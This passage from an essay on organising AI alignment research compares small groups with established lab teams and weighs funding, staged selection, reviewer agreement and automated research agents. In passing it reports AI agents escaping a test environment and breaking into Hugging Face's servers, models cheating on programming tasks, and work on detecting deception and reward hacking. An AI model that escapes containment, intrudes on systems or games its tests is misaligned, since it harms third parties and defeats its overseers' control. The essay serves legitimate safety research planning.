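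One later reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows, and that much of what he called streetlighting was people sensibly choosing problems they could solve. The reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's argument that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found Wentworth's account of selection insightful but thought researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without always aiming at the hardest part of the problem.

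Wentworth assumes in the essay that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The claim is contested even in his own example, since Geoffrey Irving, the head of Resolution, presumably doesn't regard debate as the easy option. But the selection argument doesn't depend on who is right about debate. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. If so, selecting for quick results would do little harm, but the field would have chosen the right problems by luck.

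The harder objection is that the same pressure also removes people who are making no progress. Alice, for example, was right that she had made none. A funder who ignored results would keep funding the rare person about to make a breakthrough, but also many who never will, and after six months the funder may be unable to tell them apart. AFFINE's month without output avoids this problem only because a month costs little to fund.

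A related dispute broke out in June 2026, when Nguyen and Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working alone. They said most other safety researchers measured what models can do, assessed risks, studied how models become misaligned, or worked on policy. They didn't claim this was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

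One commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment research, if you count work on supervising models that are better than their supervisors, understanding how training generalises and testing for bad behaviour. Making today's models safer may eventually lead to ways of making much more capable ones safe. Another asked why the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on understanding models should count when other people's interpretability research didn't. A third pointed out that debate, which Nguyen and Barnett included, won't keep working at every level of ability either. Somebody else defended the narrower definition, arguing that methods for current systems may tell us little about superintelligent ones.

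Nguyen and Barnett later added that the title was needlessly provocative, that they had written the post quickly, and that they weren't confident about where to draw the line. "Almost nobody" is therefore too strong. The weaker claim, that few people work on methods meant to work at any level of ability, held up fairly well in the discussion. Even the commenter who counted hundreds agreed that far more investment had gone into incremental improvements.

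Alignment already has many small organisations, but the few working on the most ambitious version of the problem include a large nonprofit and part of Google. Being small and independent evidently doesn't push a group towards neglected problems. A funder who wants variety would have to ask for it, and then wait a long time for results.

### Why there is no hit rate

Nobody can yet calculate what fraction of new agendas succeed. A reader of Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* asked how many researchers of this kind MATS or any similar programme had produced, and Shimi knew of no statistics.

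The main gap in the evidence is the number of attempts. People know about Coordinal's difficulties only because Mehta was willing to describe them. Suppose 100 projects start, everybody hears about the five that succeed, and one in five of the failed projects publishes an account. An outsider would find five successes and 19 failures and estimate a success rate of 21%, four times the true figure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* can't fill this gap because many attempts end before anyone would think to list them.

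There is also no agreed definition of success. None of Refine's five participants produced a radically new agenda, two were pursuing their own research bets at the end, and all five were satisfied with the programme. AI Safety Camp (2025) counts published papers, community resources, follow-up grants and moves into full-time safety work among the results of its tenth edition. All of these outcomes are worth having, but a programme could do well on every one without producing an agenda that makes AI safer.

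Even a complete count would need to be compared with what the same people would have done otherwise. If Leake or Mehta had joined an established team in 2022 or 2024, they might have achieved more, or they might have done work that someone else would have done anyway. Programmes could learn something about this by following the applicants they narrowly rejected.

The easiest way to start is to follow a group of projects listed before their outcomes are known. The UK's AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025. Someone could now sort these projects into new agendas and extensions of old ones, record each team's size and whether it has an experienced lead, and define success. In 2029 they could check all 60, including any that nobody has heard of since.

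## What can established teams do that small groups cannot, and what does concentration put at risk?

Almost anyone who starts a small project could have applied to an established team instead. The largest teams have models, computers and colleagues that a small grant can't pay for, and some alignment questions can't be answered without them.

The biggest advantage of established teams is access to unreleased models. An outside researcher can pay to use a commercial model or download an open-weight one, whose developer has published its parameters, but some questions require more access than that. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, gave an example from their own work. Tomek Korbak had been trying to find out why the company's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor by reading their chain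 of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Finding the cause of such a change may require comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and only the developer has those copies.

Some failures may appear only in large models or after long training, so studying them can require a lot of computing power. Large experiments also break, and a company has engineers who know the system and can repair it. A team with several research leads can also catch mistakes early. For example, one lead might notice that another's experiment would give the same result whichever explanation was true, before anyone pays to run it.

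If a method developed at an AI company works, the researchers can take it directly to the colleagues who could use it. An independent researcher has to publish it and hope that somebody at a company reads the paper, agrees with it and has time to try it. If alignment research is useful only when it changes how a handful of companies train their systems, this direct access is a very good reason to work at one of them.

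### From a research result to a product

At the leading AI companies, research and implementation are separate jobs, according to interviews MATS conducted in late 2025. Researchers test new ideas for making models safer. Implementation staff build the successful ones into products and must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

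A good research result can easily fail this test. Suppose a new filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses only 1% of ordinary ones. If 100 requests in every million are harmful, the filter will stop 95 of them and refuse about 10,000 ordinary ones. An outside researcher can measure both percentages on a test set, but doesn't know what the company's users ask for and can't see what else the filter disrupts.

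MATS concluded that people can't study implementation work outside the AI companies. The work also requires skills that software engineers usually learn over years in industry, so companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Fellowship graduates have a better chance of getting a research job, particularly if they know how to test language models. Some interviewees wanted training programmes to give fellows a large codebase and a shared computing cluster to practise on. That would teach them to navigate a large system, but not how to make trade-offs that depend on real users.

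### GPT-2 supervises GPT-4

An experiment that OpenAI's Superalignment team published in December 2023 shows how much access can add. The team wanted to know what would happen if people had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems existed, so the team used a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. If GPT-4 simply imitated its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. The researchers measured how much of the difference in ability it recovered:

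share of gap recovered = (A − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, A is GPT-4's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct answers. If W were 60%, A 75% and C 90%, GPT-4 would have recovered half of the gap between W and C.

On standard language tasks, it typically recovered about half. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers trained GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over its supervisor's. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, training on the weak labels recovered only about 10%. That low figure is concerning because this task is much closer to how companies teach models to behave.

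Nobody outside OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 in this way at the time. A small group could have had the same idea and tried it on public models, but with a much narrower gap between supervisor and student. Anthropic's more recent finding about models that learn to cheat on programming tasks also depended on the company's own training process.

### Can these teams take everyone?

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field needed more organisations because established teams couldn't hire all the good applicants. He had recently started Apollo Research and admitted that this made him biased. He agreed that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation, find a mentor and help it grow. But Apollo's first hiring round had attracted enough good applicants to staff several more organisations, and he expected that better-known teams were turning away even stronger people.

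Hobbhahn guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one also included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for either estimate. He saw independent research as a stopgap, since people with families or established careers seldom want to live on short grants.

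He also thought that the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed. Most of their staff would otherwise have had no job in alignment, and afterwards they could apply to the organisations that survived. This argument is persuasive for people whom established teams would reject, but weaker for founders. As one reader pointed out, someone who can start an organisation can probably also manage people in an existing one, and might do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that this depended on how much managing the person would get to do, how unusual their agenda was and how fast the field had to grow.

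Hobbhahn did not think a new organisation needed an original agenda. Its staff could spend a year repeating and extending other people's work, and develop their own ideas later. So this is mainly an argument for more employers, who wouldn't necessarily make the field's agendas more varied.

Funders were cautious about new organisations. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She wanted to fund more of it, including some new organisations, but had no time to run an open call. In her experience, start-up grants to new organisations, especially those with young founders, often led to complications that academic grants did not, so she set a higher bar for them. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking personally, expected the fund to prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations,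 even if it had twice as much money.

Another reader asked some established teams why they didn't just hire more people, and concluded that growth is harder than it looks. Larger organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one project's mistakes can damage the reputation of all the others.

Hobbhahn thought that a handful of existing organisations might make the field ten times larger in four years, but that doing so in two would probably take new ones. Tenfold growth in four years requires growth of 78% a year. McAleese estimated annual growth in technical staff at 21%, including staff at new organisations, and at that rate tenfold growth would take 12 years. The estimate may be too low, but it would have to be far too low for established teams to have kept to the four-year pace.

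More recent evidence also supports Hobbhahn. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Among the 11 advertisements that gave a minimum number of years of experience, the median was four. The count covers one day and only organisations with machine-readable public job feeds, and it misses anyone hired through personal contacts. Still, at least 2,000 fellows were due to finish research programmes that year. The share of early-career jobs on Anthropic's public board was about the same, although most of those jobs had nothing to do with safety.

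AI may make it even harder for beginners to get in. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could spot badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and somebody had to rewrite later. Headcount limits also stop some large teams from hiring beginners they have time to supervise.

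By November 2026, Apollo was one of four outside groups with permission to examine OpenAI's safety work from the inside, and one of its founding members, Mikita Balesni, had joined OpenAI. This shows that a new organisation can become established within a few years and train people whom a large company wants to hire. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens, since few people would be discussing Apollo if it had closed.

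### Twenty per cent of the computing power

The best-known attempt to concentrate alignment research in one team lasted less than a year. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a team that would try, within four years, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, check that it was safe, and then use a great deal of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

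Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to this. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget. OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets, and one source said this held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

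The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5% a year of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the company's total by the fourth year. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on it, so other teams' work might have counted towards the 20%.

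The team depended heavily on Sutskever's influence. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse, though one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

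Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make much more powerful models safe. Some alignment researchers would agree with them. But the company had changed its mind about which research mattered, and the largest team working on the theoretical approach was gone within a week.

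Much survived, though. Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same line of work, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. By August, according to Fortune (2024), Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI, bringing the departures to at least five of the twelve people who wrote the paper on the GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiment. Experienced people from a closed team can usually find another job, and they take their knowledge with them. Members of a small group whose grant runs out can't count on this. But if the people leaving one AI company mostly go to another, the field still depends on a few employers.

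### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under one vice-president. Such a merger could bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, or it could leave nobody senior whose only job is to raise objections.

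The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this to the technology site TNW. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior people in different teams are responsible for biological risks, cybersecurity and other areas. OpenAI added that they all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team, and nobody seems to have lost their job.

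In October OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

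Part of the dispute concerns work with outsiders. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. In their letter, Korbak and his colleagues say the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that they followed the norms of the time. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Either way, safety researchers who remain at OpenAI have a reason to be more careful about talking to independent groups. Korbak and his colleagues also ask the company in the letter to set out clearly what these researchers may do.

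### What insiders can tell everyone else

Companies already screen what their researchers publish, and the restrictions can continue after people leave. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and could take back their shares if they criticised it anyway. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Alignment researchers learn partly from frank accounts of failure, and this kind of agreement is worse for them than an unpublished paper because it can also stop people from explaining why a team closed.

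Another way around these limits is to let outsiders in. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as four groups that would examine the company's safety work from the inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They will judge how well the company's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

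The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The groups can publish their findings only after OpenAI removes confidential information. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

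So an outside group can sometimes get access without joining a company, but the company decides how much and for how long. All four of these groups are established organisations with staff and a reputation, and two people with a one-year grant would be unlikely to get access.

Independent groups can depend on a single decision-maker too. When Cotra was the only person handling technical safety grants at the field's largest funder, a small organisation that failed to interest her had few other places to seek funding. A small group is free from an employer's priorities only if several funders with different views might support it.

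Large teams can also share assumptions without anyone forcing them to. They hire people their staff already trust, and researchers at a company that sells language models naturally study ways to make language models safer. If these models turn out to be the wrong thing to study, several of the largest teams could fail together. Researchers elsewhere are freer to work on that possibility, although many choose not to.

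### Which questions suit which setting?

The best setting for a project depends on what it needs and on who would want to hear the answer.

| Research question | Best setting | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a company's newest model become harder to monitor? | The company that trained it | Researchers need copies from several stages of training |
| Does a safety method make a product worse in other ways? | The same company | The test needs the production system and real users' requests |
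| Does a common training method have unexpected side effects? | A small group first, then a company | A few people can look for them in open-weight models, and the company can check its own |
| Can someone define mathematically what a safe agent would be? | A university or a nonprofit with lasting funding | The work needs years more than computing power, and a company may lose interest |
| Are a company's safety tests good enough? | An outside group with inside access | The company's own staff are under pressure to say yes |

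Research on emergent misalignment followed the pattern in the third row, but the first experiments relied partly on OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. If companies stop offering fine-tuning for their best models, small groups will have to use open-weight models and hope the results carry over.

Theory is the easiest kind of work to do outside a company, but it can still become dependent on one. Resolution's leaders want to affect how companies train models, and Superalignment's plan to automate alignment research would have needed enormous computing power even if two people had worked out its basic ideas on a whiteboard. Small groups are a bad place for agendas whose first useful test needs an unreleased model, and a better one for agendas that can show something on a public model first, provided that someone inside a company is willing to run the next test.

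## Can a field start many projects and concentrate its people later?

Funders can start with many small projects and later concentrate on a few through staged funding. They pay many groups for a few months, review what each has produced, and give more money only to those that pass. This costs far less than supporting every project to the end, but it works only if reviewers seldom stop the best projects.

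### Thirty-two projects and four cuts

Machine-learning engineers have a similar problem when they don't know which settings will train a model best, because fully training a model with every combination would take too much compute. One solution is successive halving, an algorithm in which they train a model briefly with each combination, drop the worse half, train the rest for longer, and repeat.

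Suppose a funder does the same with 32 alignment projects. Each round lasts three months, and one unit of money pays two people for that time.

| Round | Projects | Units for each | Cost of the round | Total a surviving project has received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 31 |

The five rounds cost 160 units. Giving all 32 projects the full 31 units would cost 992, more than six times as much.

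The weak point is that the best project has to survive four cuts. If reviewers keep it with a probability of 0.8 at each cut, it reaches the last round only 41% of the time. At 0.95, it gets there 81% of the time.

For 155 units, the funder could instead pick five of the 32 projects at random and fund them to the end. The five would include the best project 16% of the time. Staged funding does better only if the best project has more than about a 63% chance of surviving each cut.

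How much harm a mistake does depends on how much the projects differ in value. If the values are heavy-tailed, the best project may be worth more than the other 31 together, so dropping it would lose most of the total. If the projects are all about equally good, the funder will probably end up with a good one anyway.

Reviewers have the least evidence at the first cut. A funder could skip it, give all 32 projects the second grant as well, and then choose eight. That would cost 192 units instead of 160, but nobody would have to stop after only three months.

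### Slow starters, expensive starters and stopped researchers

Some good projects produce no results for a long time. One that needs ten units of work before its first result would have nothing to show at three reviews, held after one, three and seven units. Reviewers who simply compared results would stop it at the first. Researchers can anticipate this, so they may choose questions that produce something within three months. Wentworth thinks this is how a field drifts towards easy problems. The Howard Hughes investigators, who wrote more major papers than similar scientists, had five years and a forgiving first review. A funder could review slow projects less often and ask what the researchers have ruled out, but this would make it harder for reviewers to spot a project that is making no progress.

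Other projects need a large sum at the start. If the first useful experiment costs eight units, a grant of one unit pays for little more than a plan, and Mehta's experience with Coordinal suggests that such a grant can do more harm than good. The funder could give the project eight units immediately, the amount other projects get in the fourth round. But it would have to choose the project on the proposal alone, and the same money could have started eight ordinary projects.

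The algorithm also doesn't account for what happens to people. In theory, it is an ideal way to explore first and concentrate later. Each round costs the same, so if the surviving teams spend their larger grants on staff, the number of jobs never falls. The field starts with 64 people in 32 pairs, then has 16 teams of four, and ends with two teams of 32.

In practice, the founders of 30 stopped projects would have to work on somebody else's agenda, and Soares's experience suggests that this is hard to arrange. Some founders would leave the field, and experienced people with secure jobs might never apply for a position with three months' pay and an even chance of more. Teams may also make poor use of so many new members. If a team's speed grows only with the square root of its size, a team of 32 works four times as fast as a team of two but spends 16 times as much on salaries. In the later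 rounds, the money might be better spent on more computing power or time than on more staff.

The teams on stopped projects could also write up what they tried and why it didn't work. Giving each of the 30 teams half a unit for this would add 15 units, or about 9%, to the total.

### How well can anyone judge a proposal?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about which AI safety proposals are better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experimental research, based on questions taken mostly from real proposals by Anthropic fellows. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

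Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only for judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

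Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. So researchers can often agree on which proposal is better when the difference is large, but they agree on little else.

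Two reviewers can agree less often than each of them is right. If each is right 62% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, they will agree only 53% of the time. Suppose the funder in the example makes each cut by pairing the projects at random and keeping whichever one a reviewer prefers. If that reviewer is right 62% of the time, the best project survives every cut 15% of the time, slightly less often than in the lottery. For two reviewers with independent mistakes to agree 77% of the time, each would have to be right about 87% of the time. With a reviewer that accurate, the best project would survive every cut 57% of the time.

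These figures hold only if reviewers' mistakes are independent. All ten researchers came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and people who have trained together may agree because they share a blind spot. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so there is no way to know which would have worked.

Reviewers in a funding scheme would have more information than these ten did, and could spend more time on each project. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and thought this was too little to form a considered opinion. Even if four people each spent an hour on every project, the first review of 32 projects would take 128 hours, compared with three months' work by 64 people. If the extra care raised the best project's chance of surviving each cut from 80% to 85%, its chance of reaching the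 end would rise from 41% to 52%.

The reasons for disagreement suggest what a small first grant can resolve. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which a short experiment can sometimes settle. Another 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix with almost no effort. But three months of results won't settle the 21% that came from researchers putting different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of making progress.

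AI models can't yet take over this reviewing. The best model in the August test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score could be off by about ten points and the ranking of models is unreliable. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

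*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. It covers a narrower question, whether a method is sound, and an alignment proposal with a sound method can still be a waste of a year. It again takes human reviewers' scores as the right answer.

### AI agents make experiments cheaper

Models struggle to choose between proposals, but they have become very good at carrying out some of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, to reduce in a small model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, checked the model's scores on safety tests and tried again.

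The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models more than four times as large and on a safety test that the agents had not trained against. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start with made no difference. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could keep trying and Chen and colleagues compared the researchers with the agents' best results. But a funder also wants the best result, and agents make repeated attempts cheap.

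*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. The newest models did better than the experts, and models' ability to choose experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is consistent with the poor scores on TASTE, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the research problem in advance. Models can be very good at finding the next experiment within an agenda without being able to tell whether the agenda is worth pursuing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found much the same in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

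Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public tests can already measure. They cite an argument that an agent's errors could go unnoticed on harder tasks, where people have to judge the results. A two-person group that relies on agents for such work therefore needs someone who can recognize the agents' errors.

### Do cheaper experiments favour small groups?

Suppose testing an idea takes 100 days of work, with 20 spent by a research lead choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and 80 spent by somebody writing and running code. In a year of 200 working days, a lead working alone can test two ideas, while a lead with four contributors can test ten.

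If agents reduce the 80 days to eight, the lead working alone can test seven ideas a year. The team of five still tests only ten, because its lead has no more time than before, although the experiments now take less than half of one contributor's time. Faster experiments therefore remove most of the advantage of having a staff, but a good lead is as valuable as before. A newcomer with the same agents could also test seven ideas a year, but the field would learn little if they were the wrong ideas.

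An established team could use the time it saves to let its contributors practise choosing research directions, which would eventually give it more leads. Or it could hire fewer people, as the organisations MATS interviewed expected to do, at least with junior staff.

Large organisations can more easily afford computing. Coordinal's last experiments used about $30,000 of computing in one month. At that rate, its entire $125,000 investment would have lasted about four months, with nothing left for salaries. A small group can do useful work with far less, as Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs suggest, but it can't compete with a company where agents run all day.

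Some companies help with these costs. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models. The credits are enough for many small experiments, but they don't pay for researchers' time or access to the most capable closed models. They also give small groups another reason to work on questions they can study with a training service.

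frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls work of this kind "number-go-up tasks", because anyone can check a numerical result. One example is an auditing game, in which researchers hide a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Agents can take over many such tasks even if nobody fully trusts them. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number at all. Small groups that specialise in running measurable experiments will probably find themselves competing with agents. Those that come up with a new measurement, or a reason to distrust an old one, will have more to offer.

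### More proposals than anyone can read

Cheap experiments also let a funder start more projects, but it must then do more reviewing. If it starts 256 projects instead of 32 and repeatedly cuts half until two remain, the best project has to survive seven cuts instead of four. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each cut, its chance of reaching the final two falls from 41% to 21%. The best of 256 projects should be better than the best of 32, but if project quality has thin tails, the difference may be too small to make up for the lower chance of selecting it.

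Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, have already faced this problem. They run a population of about ten thousand AI research agents. A few hundred are "principal investigators", which belong to labs, direct groups of other agents and compete for computing power. A person announces a topic and a budget, and the principal investigators decide whether to apply. Three AI judges then score the proposals for method, value and boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals get the money.

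One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred submissions. The work of writing proposals limits how many a human scientist submits, but an agent can write one with almost no effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting how many each lab can submit, or screening proposals quickly before a full review. They also cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 AI-generated research ideas were duplicates. If alignment agents produce duplicates at a similar rate, starting eight times as many projects will bring far less than eight times the variety.

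The boldness judge scored the same proposals about 12 points lower out of 100 than the other two judges did, and Asaria and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was too harsh or few of the ideas were bold. They also haven't yet compared their scheme with the same agents working without it. The scheme's first topic was training language models more efficiently, which illustrates how easily cheap research can speed up AI development instead of making AI safer.

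This system lets a funder stop a project without putting anyone out of work. An agent whose proposal fails can apply again the next day. If agents do most of the first round, a human researcher could test several ideas and drop the weak ones before giving up a job or recruiting a partner.

### Groups that share equipment

A field can also keep its groups separate but let them share what none could afford alone. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* proposes starting with small collaborations between academic scientists, engineers and people who work on policy. Each would take on a narrow problem, such as one assumption in a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use). As the groups developed a common language, they would link up into larger ones and eventually ask governments for shared computing power and access to companies' models.

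The model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists studying different questions share accelerators. The essay contrasts this with the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, for which governments set a single narrow goal. It argues that alignment researchers know too little about the dangers to choose one goal now, and that if they waited for an accident or an arms race, a government would choose one for them.

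Shared equipment would solve a real problem for small groups. According to the essay, they mostly can't afford to work on models larger than GPT-2. That is too pessimistic now that they can download much larger ones, but they still can't study how a company trains its best models. Linking the groups gradually would also let people work together once their results support the same conclusion, without a reviewer having to choose the best project at the start.

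However, nobody in this plan has the job of deciding that two agendas should merge or that one should stop. Physicists joined CERN because they all needed an accelerator. Someone who works on a mathematical definition of a safe agent may not need the same equipment as someone who studies deception in language models. According to the essay, academics are also unlikely to organise themselves across disciplines any time soon. Large shared projects also compete with other research for money. In the 1990s, physicists from another branch told the US Congress that a planned particle collider would take money from their field, and the government cancelled the collider.

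### Several small teams in one building

Hubs are a more modest version. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power at sites in San Francisco and Berlin, and projects can apply for one or all three. The latest call for applications closed on 31 October 2026. Foresight, an American nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, says it wants to prevent computing power, talent and decisions from becoming too centralised.

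At a hub, two people with a grant can ask others for help when their code fails or their result looks too good. Duplicated work is also easier to notice. Hubs are useful for staged funding mainly because when a project stops, its members may already know the people nearby and what they are working on, so they can join another team more easily than a pair working at home could.

But a hub full of beginners is still short of research leads. It would have to persuade a few experienced people to spend part of each week advising projects that aren't theirs, and their own teams would lose that time. Foresight also prefers projects that put AI at the centre of their work and whose members will work there in person. Those preferences make sense for a community, but they leave out some theorists and anyone who can't move to San Francisco or Berlin.

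### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives larger grants, mostly to people who already have a workplace. Its first round awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000, with grants between £50,000 and £1 million. According to *The Alignment Project*, the program can also offer grantees computing power and a researcher from the institute's alignment team to discuss their ideas with.

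The recipients show where the extra research leads might come from. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues on rules and incentives for controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way to train models that makes the outcome easier to predict. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for work on Scientist AI, the system without goals that Dung and Mai discussed. People like these can already choose a question and supervise others, and their universities pay many of the costs. They need someone to tell them what is already known about alignment, which takes much less of an alignment lead's time than training a student.

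The fund's backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Having several backers makes the fund less dependent on one decision-maker, although some of them are companies whose methods the funded researchers might criticise.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a selection process that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then had experts review the full proposals. Cutting 800 applications to about 100 is equivalent to halving the pool three times, and this happened before anyone had run an experiment. If the best application had a 0.8 chance of surviving each halving, it would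 have made the shortlist only about half the time.

The project also has no public plan for what comes after a successful first grant. The institute said applications for another round would open in summer 2026, but by August it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants. Grantees with good results may have to look for another funder.

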